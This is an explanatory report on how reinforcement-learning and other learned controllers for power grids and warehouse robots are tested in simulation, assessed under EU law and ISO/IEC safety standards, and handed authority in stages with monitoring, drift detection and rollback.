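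Protection is also simpler in simulation than on a real grid. In the 2026 contest, a line disconnects immediately above ρ = 2, or after more than three overloaded steps in a row. A line at ρ = 1.9, or 1.9 times its current limit, can stay in service for 15 minutes while producing 3.6 times as much heat as it would at the limit. Training on this rule would not teach an agent about the high voltage that started the Iberian blackout or the contact with trees that started the North American one.

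Simulated attacks can also make a worse strategy score higher. In the local tests, a controller whose only action was to reconnect lines completed 92 of 764 weeks, while one that did nothing completed 152. Reconnecting a line exposed its region to another simulated attack, so the first controller faced 3,513 attacks and the second faced 1,226. Taken at face value, the result would suggest that operators should leave lines out of service after a fault.

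A plan made with a simple model can fail in a more accurate one. An optimiser that used a simplified power-flow model completed only 70 of the 764 weeks by itself, and 485 of its failures came from generator changes that the simulator could not carry out. The same optimiser was the most useful part of the full controller, which simulated each proposal before using it. Removing the optimiser reduced the number of completed weeks from 706 to 631.

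Software may also behave differently after installation. Whenever the topology changed, the researchers' controller updated its estimates of how power would shift when it ran on their own computers, but the same code kept using the estimates for the original topology on the competition's platform. The local tests therefore examined a slightly different controller from the one that competed, even though no physical equipment was involved.

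In warehouses, the largest differences between simulation and reality are likely to involve people and wear. The simulated pickers in the Dematic study always followed instructions, and the simulated robots in the MIT and Symbotic study never started late. Real floors get wet, wheels wear down and batteries weaken. Engineers can test for these differences by varying friction, delays and walking speed in the simulator across the ranges they measure on site. Five such quantities with three values each give 243 combinations, few enough to test them all.

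The simulator needs testing as well. If a robot makes 59 measured stops and all are within the distance the simulator predicted, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops under those conditions will also be within it. To have the same confidence about 99.9% of stops, they need about 3,000 measured stops, all within the predicted distance. A grid company can feed a recorded week into its simulator, including the operators' actions, and compare the predicted line loads with the measured ones. If the simulator underestimates ρ by 0.04, an agent set to intervene at 0.95 won't act until the actual value reaches 0.99.

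The best evidence would come from comparing the same agent's performance in simulation and on a working site. Every edition of the competitions took place in simulation, and the Dematic and MIT studies also tested their fleets only in simulation. Work on local grids is moving toward such comparisons. Researchers at RWTH Aachen and the energy company E.ON examined how several kinds of uncertainty affect a learned controller and then modified it, according to RWTH Aachen's *Paper on AI in low-voltage grids accepted at SEST 2026* (2026). Until topology agents and robot fleets have been compared directly, simulated failure rates are best used to reject bad agents rather than to predict how good ones will perform.

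### A checklist for published results

A *seed* is the number that starts a random number generator, so training with several seeds shows whether a good result was luck.

| What to check | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | A short test can't reveal rare failures | Zhang and colleagues tested one grid on 10 episodes of 72 hours; ten clean runs would still allow a failure rate of 26% |
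| Seeds | One lucky training run passes for a reliable method | Zetto and colleagues averaged four runs, but took each at its best point in training |
| Stress cases | An easy test makes every controller look safe | All four versions of Malik's controller survived every step on the larger grid |
| Baselines | A method may be worse than doing nothing | In Zetto and colleagues' comparison, a common learning algorithm survived 1.1% of steps and doing nothing survived 10.5% |
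| Separate test data | Developers tune the agent to the test | One team in 2020 lost ten points on new scenarios |
| Average or worst case | A good average hides a few disasters | An average peak of ρ = 0.85 may include episodes above 1 |

The choice of average can change the apparent risk several times over. Zetto and colleagues' best agent survived 98.4% of steps on average. In 100 month-long episodes, that could mean that two failed after a fifth of the month, a monthly blackout rate of 2%, or that 16 failed with a tenth of the month left, a rate of 16%. Scores that combine safety with cost are even harder to interpret. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed five more weeks in the final test than in the earlier one, yet its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39. The useful figures for judging safety are the number of episodes that failed and the worst overload in any of them.

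## What laws and standards require before deployment

After testing its agent, a company usually has to satisfy someone outside the design team, such as a regulator, an independent assessor or a customer's safety department. The evidence it needs depends mainly on the agent's job. A program that prevents harm faces much stricter requirements than one that saves money, even if both use the same neural network.

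### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. For electricity supply, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also moved the detailed AI rules for machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's law on machine safety.

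| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, including electricity supply and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in certain other regulated products, and the deadline for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

As of December 2026, none of the duties in the table applies yet. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers the type and model, so a supplier could sell an unchanged tool to another grid company in 2029 without meeting the new duties. It is debatable whether retraining an agent on new data counts as a significant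 design change.

### Whether a grid tool is a safety component

Under European Union law, an AI system in electricity supply is high-risk if its provider intends it as a *safety component*. The amended definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure may endanger people or property. The law excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, automation or performance optimisation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

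A tool that picks the cheapest redispatch plan from several that have passed an N-1 check is probably not a safety component, because its failure would only make the grid company overpay. An agent that switches lines by itself during an overload almost certainly is one, because a wrong action could cut power to a hospital.

An agent that recommends topology actions to an operator falls between these cases. Its provider could argue that a bad recommendation harms nobody, because the operator and the contingency analysis software would reject it. That argument is weaker if operators accept most advice without studying it, because the agent's faults then affect the grid. A provider that uses this argument to stay outside the high-risk rules should therefore have evidence that operators reject bad advice, and grid researchers have not yet published any.

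The preamble to the original AI Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. This description seems to exclude an agent that regulates voltage all day, because the grid would need that agent to function. The Act's definition of a safety component, however, includes the agent because its failure would be dangerous. The definition is binding and the preamble is only a guide to it, so a cautious provider would assume that such an agent is covered.

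The Act also lets a provider document that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. A tool that sorts alarms by substation might qualify, but one that chooses how to respond to them would be less likely to.

### What a high-risk grid agent has to show

The AI Act's main technical duties match much of the work that engineers would do anyway.

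| Duty | What it requires | What a learned grid controller can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test against thresholds set in advance | A hazard list, constraints and simulated failure rates |
| Accuracy and robustness | Perform consistently and withstand faults, errors and manipulation, with backup plans where appropriate | Tests with false or missing measurements, a shield, and a conventional fallback |
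| Human oversight | Enable people to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override it and stop it safely | Override controls and operator training, but little evidence of how well operators catch mistakes |
| Record-keeping | Log events automatically | A full record of observations, proposals and blocked actions |

The Act does not set a maximum failure rate. The provider chooses measures and thresholds suited to the system's purpose, so a test against thresholds set in advance could be demanding or easy. Technical standards are supposed to make these choices more uniform, but their delay was one reason for the postponement.

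Human oversight includes a way to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. On a grid, the provider would need to show that the fallback takes over when the agent is stopped, because switching off the agent alone would not meet this duty.

The provider of a grid system checks its own compliance. It must prepare technical documentation that authorities can examine, but no independent body has to approve the agent before it goes into service. A grid company buying an agent should therefore ask for the test results and the raw episodes behind them, rather than rely on the provider's declaration alone.

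### Learned parts in warehouse machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires an outside body to assess six categories of machinery and components, according to a summary by the European Parliament. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the outside body can examine a specimen of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine individually.

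The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. A neural network that keeps learning on site clearly qualifies, but many manufacturers will freeze theirs before sale so that it stops learning. According to Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, the category includes frozen networks, because the unpredictable behaviour that concerns regulators comes from the original training. On a narrower reading, a frozen network does not evolve, so its manufacturer might avoid an outside assessment. It is safer for manufacturers to plan for the broad reading, because a frozen network can still miss a person for reasons nobody foresaw, and withdrawing a fleet for reassessment would cost far more than an assessment before sale.

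EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a guide from a French workplace-safety organisation, cites a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects machine safety. An agent that only assigns tasks or sets priorities is different, since the European Union specifies that AI does not have a safety function merely because it is built into a regulated machine. Zheng and colleagues' priority-setting agent would therefore probably need no outside assessment, provided the robots' stop functions work regardless of the priorities it sets.

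Under the Machinery Regulation, a self-evolving control system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. A shield with fixed boundaries is a natural way to meet the first rule, since the boundaries don't change as the agent learns.

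The European Commission has to add further AI requirements to the regulation by August 2028, reflecting those in the AI Act. The aim is to spare manufacturers two assessments of the same machine. In August 2026, EUROGIP noted that no harmonised standard on AI was yet available under the regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use suitable AI Act standards once the EU has formally recognised them. Until then, a manufacturer and its assessor have to agree on what evidence is enough without an official test.

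A warehouse agent can also be high-risk because of how it treats workers. The AI Act's list includes systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. The requirements for employment systems are among those postponed to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. An agent that sends the nearest free picker to a shelf may fall outside this category, but one that learns who works fastest and gives that person more work is probably covered. Even limiting each person's pace to protect workers requires software that measures how fast each of them works.

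### The reliability that robot standards ask for

The law mostly states aims, and technical standards turn them into numbers and tests. ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. It requires the system that detects people to reach *performance level d*, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The rating covers the whole chain from sensor to brakes. If the sensor contributes 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours, the controller 0.2 and the brakes 0.6, each part would meet the limit alone, but the total of 1.1 exceeds it.

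ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms, with one part for manufacturers and the other for companies that install the arms. In North America, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots and also has separate parts for manufacturers and installers. A mobile robot with an arm may have to meet both. The United States has no federal workplace safety rule specifically for robots, so these standards matter there mainly through contracts and employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards.

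Performance levels correspond roughly to the *safety integrity levels* (SIL) in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The table gives the rates for functions that the system needs continuously or often.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable performance level | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | b or c | 11 years |
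| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | d | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | None | 11,400 years |

For functions needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 instead limits the probability that they fail when needed. At SIL 2, that probability must be between 0.1% and 1%.

These figures describe random hardware failures, such as a sensor burning out. For software errors, IEC 61508 instead requires engineers to specify, write, review and test the program in prescribed ways. A neural network that fails to detect a person fits neither approach well, because no component has broken and every line of code may be correct.

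Negri's perception target of 98% allows the system to miss one hazard in 50. If ten people an hour step into a robot's path, that is 0.2 misses an hour, 200,000 times the limit for performance level d. The comparison is rough because the two figures count different kinds of failure and a robot has several chances to detect each person. It still matters because a wrong classification can cause a collision just as a broken sensor can.

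The physical tests also rely on the sensor being conventional. ISO 3691-4 uses cylinders to represent parts of a person, one lying across the robot's path and one standing upright. A laser scanner that detects the cylinders will probably detect a leg of similar size, because it measures reflected light without having to recognise the object. A neural network could detect every cylinder and still miss someone kneeling under a rack in an unusual jacket. An assessor would need varied tests with realistic human figures to judge such a network.

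The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 discourages using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, takes a more detailed approach based on what the AI does and how well existing methods can assess it.

A network that decides when a robot stops is part of the safety function. A traffic agent is outside the safety function but may still affect it, for example by crowding robots together. An agent with no influence on the safety function needs no special treatment, provided engineers can prove the separation. The report also sorts AI into three groups: AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. A small network with proven output limits might fall into the second group, while a large vision network could fall into the third.

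The technical report offers guidance but no requirements, which the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to supply. Until assessors have those requirements and some experience applying them, two assessors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same neural network.

### What grid rules demand

Reliability rules apply to the grid company whatever software it uses, including a learned agent. European rules from 2017 require each transmission company to run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes and to prepare remedies if losing one component would push the grid beyond its limits. North American standards require an assessment at least every 30 minutes. An agent that acts every five minutes could make three decisions between European checks and six between North American ones, so the company needs a separate check before each action.

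The European rules do not require N-1 security during a switching sequence or while a company is preparing and carrying out a remedy. A company may therefore plan to run a line close to its limit and rely on switching to relieve it after a fault. If a learned topology agent chooses that switching action, its failure could cause the overload that the N-1 rule is meant to prevent. The company would then struggle to argue that the agent only optimises costs.

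In North America, the federal energy regulator certified NERC in 2006 as the organisation responsible for electric reliability, which makes its standards legally binding. Those standards assign reliability decisions to certified operators. They also require companies to monitor whether their alarm systems are working, which FirstEnergy had no means of doing in 2003. NERC's comments to the US Department of Energy on AI and its white paper on AI in real-time operations are not legally binding.

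Grid companies mostly describe AI in ways that fit this division of responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of insights and recommendations that help operators make faster decisions. An agent that operated switches without approval would be a much larger change, and a company would have to explain which certified operator was responsible for each action.

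NERC's cybersecurity standards require companies to authorise and document changes to critical control systems. *AI in the Control Room*, by the operator-training company HSI, points out that these standards were not written for AI that learns or changes often. If new network weights count as a change, an agent that retrains every night needs a new authorisation every day. Freezing the agent between planned updates would avoid this.

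New York's regulator has started by ordering electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the order of 17 September 2026 gave them 60 days to do so. The regulator will assess those policies against common governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year.

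The order covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it applies to a utility's agent even when an operator makes the final decision. In this respect it is broader than the EU's high-risk category. But an inventory and policies do not show that any particular agent is safe.

### Safety cases and the AMLAS method

A company facing several overlapping requirements can organise its evidence in a *safety case*, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects them. Suppose the claim is that a robot always stops before reaching a person, and the evidence is 3,000 successful test stops. The argument must show that the test floor was at least as slippery as the real one, because otherwise the robot may take longer to stop in the warehouse than it did in the tests.

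AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides engineers through the part of a safety case that deals with machine learning. It has six stages:

1. *Scope.* Define what the learned component does and which hazards it can contribute to.
2. *Requirements.* Turn the safety requirements for the whole system into requirements that engineers can test on the component.
3. *Data.* Show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
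4. *Learning.* Justify the choice of model and training method.
5. *Verification.* Show that the trained model meets its requirements, using data its developers did not train it on.
6. *Deployment.* Show that the requirements still hold after installation, including when inputs fall outside the expected range.

Each stage produces claims and evidence, so an assessor can trace a test result back to the hazard that made the test necessary. The method was designed mainly for supervised learning, where developers collect labelled examples before training. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data in a simulator, so in the third stage engineers have to justify the simulator, the range of scenarios and the reward. York researchers have proposed AMLAS-RL, an adaptation for reinforcement learning.

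### One warehouse claim, from hazard to evidence

A safety case for an agent that assigns tasks might claim that the agent cannot endanger a worker by overcrowding a zone with robots. Negri's scenario of 50 robots in a system designed for 20 is an example of this hazard.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Requirement it helps to meet | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty robots per zone is a safe limit | Reaction times and stopping distances measured with 20 robots at full load | Risk assessment under the Machinery Regulation | Obtainable |
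| The agent cannot exceed the limit | Fixed software that reserves a place before a robot enters, with every case of its logic tested | IEC 61508 software rules, if safety depends on the limit | Obtainable |
| The software counts robots correctly | Tests with late, lost and false position reports | The same software rules | Partly obtainable, because engineers cannot test every combination |
| Robots can stop even if the limit fails | A protective stop rated at performance level d and tested in an overcrowded zone | ISO 3691-4 | Obtainable if the stop does not depend on shared computing |
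| The agent does not bring robots near people much more often | Recorded encounters with and without the agent | None of the standards above sets a limit | Missing |

The first four steps hardly depend on the neural network. They would hold even if the agent chose its actions at random, so they are convincing, and the company can retrain the agent without repeating most of the work.

A protective stop can still meet its standard while injuries become more frequent. Suppose one stop in 10 million ends in an injury, perhaps because the floor is wet. At 5,000 stops a day, the site would expect an injury about every five and a half years. If a new agent sends robots through busier aisles and stops rise to 20,000 a day, the expected interval falls to 16 months, even though the stop is as reliable as before. The company would have to set its own limit on encounters that trigger a stop, and count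 them.

### One grid claim, from hazard to evidence

For a topology agent, a suitable claim is that its actions never leave the grid unable to survive the loss of a single component.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Requirement it helps to meet | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid stays within its limits after any single loss | A contingency analysis of each proposed action, covering voltage as well as line loading | European and North American reliability rules | Obtainable with existing software |
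| The analysis uses the real state of the grid | Confirmed switch positions, data-quality alarms and tests with false readings | Reliability rules, and robustness under the AI Act | Partly obtainable, because some errors go unnoticed |
| The grid is safe while switches are moving | A simulation after each switch in the sequence | The European N-1 rule exempts switching sequences | Obtainable, but the company sets the criterion |
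| Operators reject a bad recommendation | Trials that mix good and bad advice | Human oversight under the AI Act | Missing |
| The agent finds a remedy in time | Simulated and replayed emergencies | Accuracy and robustness under the AI Act, which sets no failure rate | Weak |

The contingency analysis can reject a bad action but cannot supply a replacement. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller also simulated its proposals, and it still failed in some weeks. The grid company therefore needs a separate argument for cases where the agent has no acceptable proposal. If the company can show that a prepared redispatch plan would work in the time available, it can accept the agent's weakness in the last row. Otherwise, the whole claim rests on simulated performance.

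Even the first step has a limit, because engineers could catch a disconnection like the one near Granada in the Iberian blackout only if they got the relay settings from the companies that own the plants and added them to the model.

### Should a learned component ever carry a safety function?

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today that AI should never be responsible for warehouse safety. The best argument for this is that there is no way to establish that a complex neural network is reliable enough. Testing to the failure rates in the standards takes too long to repeat after every update. A laser scanner with fixed logic fails in known ways, and engineers have decades of experience with them.

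The opposing view is that a learned component may perform a safety function if the evidence is good enough. The Machinery Regulation allows for this possibility by providing an assessment route for such components. Conventional sensors also have blind spots. A scanner mounted near the floor covers only a thin horizontal slice of the aisle and can miss an outstretched arm or a hanging load above it. If a learned camera system detects these things, banning it could leave workers less safe.

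The company can get much of this benefit without replacing the scanner. Suppose the scanner detects 95% of dangerous approaches and the camera detects 80% of those the scanner misses. If either can stop the robot, only 1% go undetected. A camera that replaced the scanner would need to detect 99% to do as well. If the camera can only add stops, the original protection remains when the camera fails, and the main drawback is unnecessary stops. The company would still have to check that the robot can stop safely wherever the camera might halt it.

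This arrangement is safe only while the robot's other limits stay the same. A company that sees fewer near misses may let its robots drive faster. At the higher speed, the scanner alone may no longer stop a robot in time, so a camera failure would endanger people. The camera would then be a safety component, even though its software had not changed, and the company would need the evidence it had avoided collecting.

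AI that helps staff find hazards is easier to accept because, if it overlooks a dangerous crossing, the protective stops there still work. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why AI Could Become Standard in Logistics Safety by 2030* (2026) describes safety teams rethinking how they identify risks from moving workers, vehicles and machines.

On present evidence, the strict position is right for large vision networks that are a robot's only way to detect people. It is too broad as a permanent rule, because a small network with a narrow task and proven limits may eventually meet the same standard as conventional software. For that to happen, assessors need agreed tests for misclassification, and manufacturers need to measure failure rates on working sites.

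Adding a cautious learned layer is a less suitable compromise for grids, because an extra disconnection can itself spread a failure. Relays should keep their fixed logic. A learned agent can still recommend or carry out actions earlier, when there is time to check them, but the grid company should have a conventional remedy for every fault the agent is supposed to handle. If it doesn't, the agent is performing a safety function, even if its provider doesn't describe it as one.

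## Handing over control in stages and monitoring it afterwards

After an agent has passed its tests and been approved, the company still has little evidence of how it behaves on the actual site. The company can gather that evidence by giving the agent more authority in stages, and can take authority away if the results are poor.

### Five stages of authority

The table lists five stages and gives example conditions for moving between them. A company should write down its own conditions before each stage begins, because after months of work it will be tempted to accept whatever results it has.

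| Stage | What the agent does | What engineers measure | Reason to move on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Makes decisions from past data | Broken limits, responses to missing or faulty data | No unsafe proposal gets past the checks in a full year of records | Any unsafe proposal gets past them, which means more training |
| Shadow mode | Makes decisions from live data, but nobody carries them out | Late answers, disagreements with staff, simulated effects | Proposals are at least as good as staff decisions in every season | Live data cause errors that replay did not reveal |
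| Advice | Recommends actions to a person | Rejected advice, time taken to decide, results of accepted advice | Accepted advice works as predicted, and staff still reject bad advice | Staff accept bad advice, or near misses increase |
| Limited authority | Carries out a few kinds of action in a small area, with an independent stop | Blocked actions, near misses, use of the fallback | Near misses are no more common than before, and the stop works in every test | The stop fails once, or near misses increase |
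| Wider authority | Controls more actions, areas or hours | The same quantities, separately for each area | Each extension meets the conditions for limited authority | Any area does worse than before |

Replaying past records exposes the agent to frozen meters, late messages and maintenance outages that simulators tend to leave out. A year of five-minute records covers 105,120 decisions, but an ordinary year may not contain a major fault, so engineers should add the worst days from earlier years.

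In shadow mode, a high rate of agreement with operators is weak evidence that the agent chooses well. If operators switch something in only 3% of steps, an agent that never does anything agrees with them 97% of the time. Engineers should look only at the steps in which the agent or the operators acted, simulate both choices and record which one left the grid more secure. They also have to simulate any sequence of actions the agent plans. If it plans three switching actions in a row, it can't observe the result of the first, because only the operators' actions are carried out on the real grid.

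An agent that only gives advice can still cause harm, because a person may act on a bad recommendation. With limited authority, the agent can act without that person's approval. A grid agent might start with two substations and act only while every line's loading (ρ) is below 0.9. A warehouse agent might assign tasks in a single zone. The independent stop has to work even if the agent's software, network connection or power supply fails, and on a grid it must also start the fallback. A stop that works in 300 out of 300 tests could still fail up to 1% of the time, so relays and the robots' own protective stops have to stay in place as backups.

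A company that widens the agent's authority should change one thing at a time, or it won't know what caused a problem. It should also account for the added risk of running the agent in more places. If one zone has run for 30 days without a near miss, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 a day, at 95% confidence. If the company then hands over ten similar zones at once, it could have an average of one near miss a day.

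### Why a falling override rate can mislead

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that staff reject. A falling rate does not by itself show that the agent is ready for more authority, because automation bias can also lower it.

Suppose a grid agent makes 1,000 recommendations each quarter, and operators override 12% of them in spring and 4% in summer. A safety check removes some of the agent's proposals before operators see them. A near miss here means that a line passed 98% of its limit after operators followed a recommendation.

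| | Spring | Summer, if the advice improved | Summer, if operators became less attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Bad recommendations | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 80 | 16 | 30 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 40 | 24 | 10 |
| Bad recommendations carried out | 20 | 4 | 70 |
| Proposals blocked by the check | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Near misses | 6 | 1 | 21 |

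The override rate is the same in both versions of the summer, but operators carry out 4 bad recommendations in one and 70 in the other. The company can't count bad recommendations directly, but it can estimate the number by having engineers review a random sample, which must include recommendations that operators accepted.

Blocked proposals and near misses are easier to count, and in this example they show which explanation is right. Software should count the near misses, because inattentive staff will also report fewer of them. A fall in blocked proposals is a sign of improvement only if nobody has loosened the check.

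A more direct test mixes recommendations that engineers know to be bad into a simulator session. If operators normally reject 80% of them, the chance that they reject three or fewer out of ten is less than one in 1,000, so even a short session can reveal a large drop in attention. Operators are probably more alert during a test than on an ordinary night shift, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

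In a warehouse, the corresponding figures are the numbers of declined tasks, blocked assignments and protective stops near people. Pickers may also decline fewer tasks because they fear a penalty, whether or not the advice has improved.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

An agent can work well for a year and then fail because the site has changed. Engineers call it *drift* when conditions move away from those in the training data.

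The simplest monitor checks whether each measurement is within the range that occurred in training. That misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. A better monitor calculates

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of current measurements, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ a matrix that describes how they vary together. Suppose two neighbouring solar parks usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both produce two standard deviations more than average, D² is about 4. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other two below, D² is 80, although neither reading is unusual by itself. The cause could be a cloud, a broken meter or a disconnected park, and in each case an operator should look before the agent acts.

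The threshold determines how many false alarms operators get. If the data follow a normal distribution, D² exceeds 9.2 in 1% of steps, which is about three false alarms a day. At a threshold of 20, there would be one about every 11 weeks. Real grid data have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so engineers should set the threshold from past records.

Some changes leave the inputs looking normal. Worn brakes lengthen a robot's stopping distance without altering its reported position or speed. To detect such changes, the monitor can compare predictions with results and keep a running total of the excess error:

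S ← max(0, S + e − 0.02).

On a grid, e could be the size of the error in predicted line loading. While e stays at 0.01, S stays at zero. If an outdated line model raises e to 0.04, S grows by 0.02 at each step and reaches an alarm level of 0.2 after ten steps, or 50 minutes. An alarm for single errors above 0.1 would not go off.

The company knows about the changes it plans, such as a new rack layout, robot model or transmission line, so it doesn't need a monitor to detect them. Some of these changes make the old policy unusable. For example, the priority-setting network in the MIT and Symbotic study can't be used on a floor of a different size. The effects of other changes are harder to judge because the agent keeps producing plausible decisions. Before any planned change, the company should suspend the agent's authority, update the simulator and start again with replay. Recorded data from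 the old layout will be only partly relevant, so shadow mode has to supply more of the evidence.

### Retraining, versions and rollback

A retrained controller is untested, so the company should repeat its internal approval, and it may need new legal approval too. Replay, a few weeks of shadow mode and a trial in one area may be enough after routine retraining on newer data. If the agent gains new actions or sensors, it should go through every stage again.

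For each version of a controller, engineers need to store the weights, the training data, the simulator, the shield settings, the alarm thresholds and the exact order of the inputs. Every logged decision should include the version number, or investigators won't know which controller made it.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. It can be dangerous if engineers restore only part of the earlier version. Suppose a new power line adds a measurement at position 40 in the list of inputs. If engineers restore the old weights but keep the new list, the old network will treat every later measurement as if it came from a different line. They can rehearse a rollback in shadow mode to find such mistakes.

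After a physical change to the grid, the company may have no suitable version to go back to, because a policy trained on the old grid doesn't fit the new one. The company therefore needs the conventional fallback ready before it connects a new line.

TenneT already controls updates to GridOptions, its conventional planning tool, in a similar way. Viebahn and colleagues explain that computing new switching plans every day could keep operators waiting too long and overwhelm them with unfamiliar plans, so the tool's first deployment offered a fixed shortlist. Engineers analyse many past days to find better plans, evaluate them with the operators, and then update the list, for example once a month. Monthly updates of a learned policy could follow the same procedure, although a neural network is much harder to review than a list of switch positions.

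### What companies used in 2025 and 2026

Most of the AI that warehouse and grid companies reported in these two years was not reinforcement learning, and much of it did not control anything. The table also includes State Grid's earlier work in Jiangsu.

| System | Method | Does it act? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's DeepFleet | Learned prediction of robot movement | No, it predicts | Measured prediction errors |
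| Amazon's Proteus | AI of unspecified type | Yes, in dock areas | Company statements |
| TenneT's GridOptions | Classical optimisation | No, it advises | Calculated line loadings |
| RL2Grid, with RTE and 50Hertz | Reinforcement learning | Only in simulation | Benchmark scores |
| PJM's HyperQ | AI of unspecified type | No, it reviews documents | Company statements |
| US Genesis Mission grid projects | Mostly learned simulators and language models | No, they support planning and analysis | Goals |
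| Shenzhen's self-restoring grid | AI of unspecified type | Yes | One simulated fault, reported by the company |
| State Grid's voltage control in Jiangsu | Reinforcement learning | It computes control actions | Numerical studies with real grid data |
| State Grid's dispatch agent in Xinchang | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Company statements |

### Amazon's DeepFleet and Proteus

DeepFleet is a set of four neural-network designs that Amazon Robotics trained on the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of robots. According to *DEEPFLEET* (2025), the models learn to predict what robots will do next. Their training is not reinforcement learning because it does not reward faster deliveries. The company suggests that reinforcement learning could later adapt the models to other tasks.

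The design that performed best overall predicts each robot's next action from its recent history and surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. It learned from about 5 million robot-hours of data. Researchers tested the designs on seven days of held-out data from seven warehouse floors, comparing 60 seconds of each model's predicted movement with the robots' actual movement.

| Model | Parameters | Average position error | Error in congestion delay |
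|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and its surroundings | 97 million | 8.7 metres | 3.4% |
| Robot and the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 metres | 9.6% |
| Floor as a graph | 13 million | 10.8 metres | 14.2% |
| Floor as an image | 900 million | 25.0 metres | 186.6% |

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If the true share is 20%, an error of 3.4% means a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%. The best model therefore predicts how crowded a floor will be much better than it predicts where each robot will be. Its position error of 8.7 metres is too large for keeping robots apart, but the model could help a planner send work to quieter areas.

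These tests correspond to replay. DeepFleet has learned how robots move under Amazon's existing traffic software. If a planner used its forecasts to reroute robots, they would start to move differently from those in the training data, and Amazon would have to check the forecasts again. In the paper, the researchers "eventually hope" for uses beyond simulation.

BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that the current model of Proteus, a mobile robot that works on its own, moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms at 25 US sites, but only in dock areas. A new version, due in Europe in the first half of 2027, can work across warehouse floors. Staff will tell it in ordinary language what they need, and an Amazon Robotics executive says it will work out the priority, route and timing itself.

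The new Proteus's working area and the number of decisions it makes would thus both grow at once. Experience in the docks is useful evidence about its brakes and sensors, but less useful for predicting how it would perform in aisles full of pickers. Amazon's announcement included no figures for protective stops or near misses, which a warehouse's safety staff would need before accepting the wider role.

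### European grid companies

TenneT began with a small part of its grid too. GridOptions plans for nine substations in a congested part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, where new solar parks have changed the flows. Its calculations run on the evening before, so operators can wait about an hour for the results. The full method works in four steps:

1. A fast, simplified calculation finds the line loadings for every permitted topology, with all lines in service and after each possible loss.
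2. The software keeps topologies that stay within limits for long periods, and searches for good sequences of them.
3. It groups similar plans and selects about 20 to 30 that differ in useful ways.
4. The program that TenneT uses in normal operations recalculates those plans more accurately, and operators compare them on a dashboard.

Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. For a line at ρ = 1.15, a 10% cut would leave a slight overload at 1.04, while a 20% cut would lower ρ to 0.92. The researchers calculated the reported reductions from forecasts and did not measure them after operators switched the lines. They propose checking plans afterwards against real-time data, which would give stronger evidence.

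Other European companies are at earlier stages. RTE and 50Hertz worked with Marchesini and colleagues on RL2Grid, which is a benchmark rather than a control-room trial. In its *Network Topology Optimisation* project, Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, concluded that topology software will become an essential daily aid for control rooms. But NESO finds that such software is currently confined to test environments or gives operators limited support, and that only a handful of grid companies have begun to use machine learning for it.

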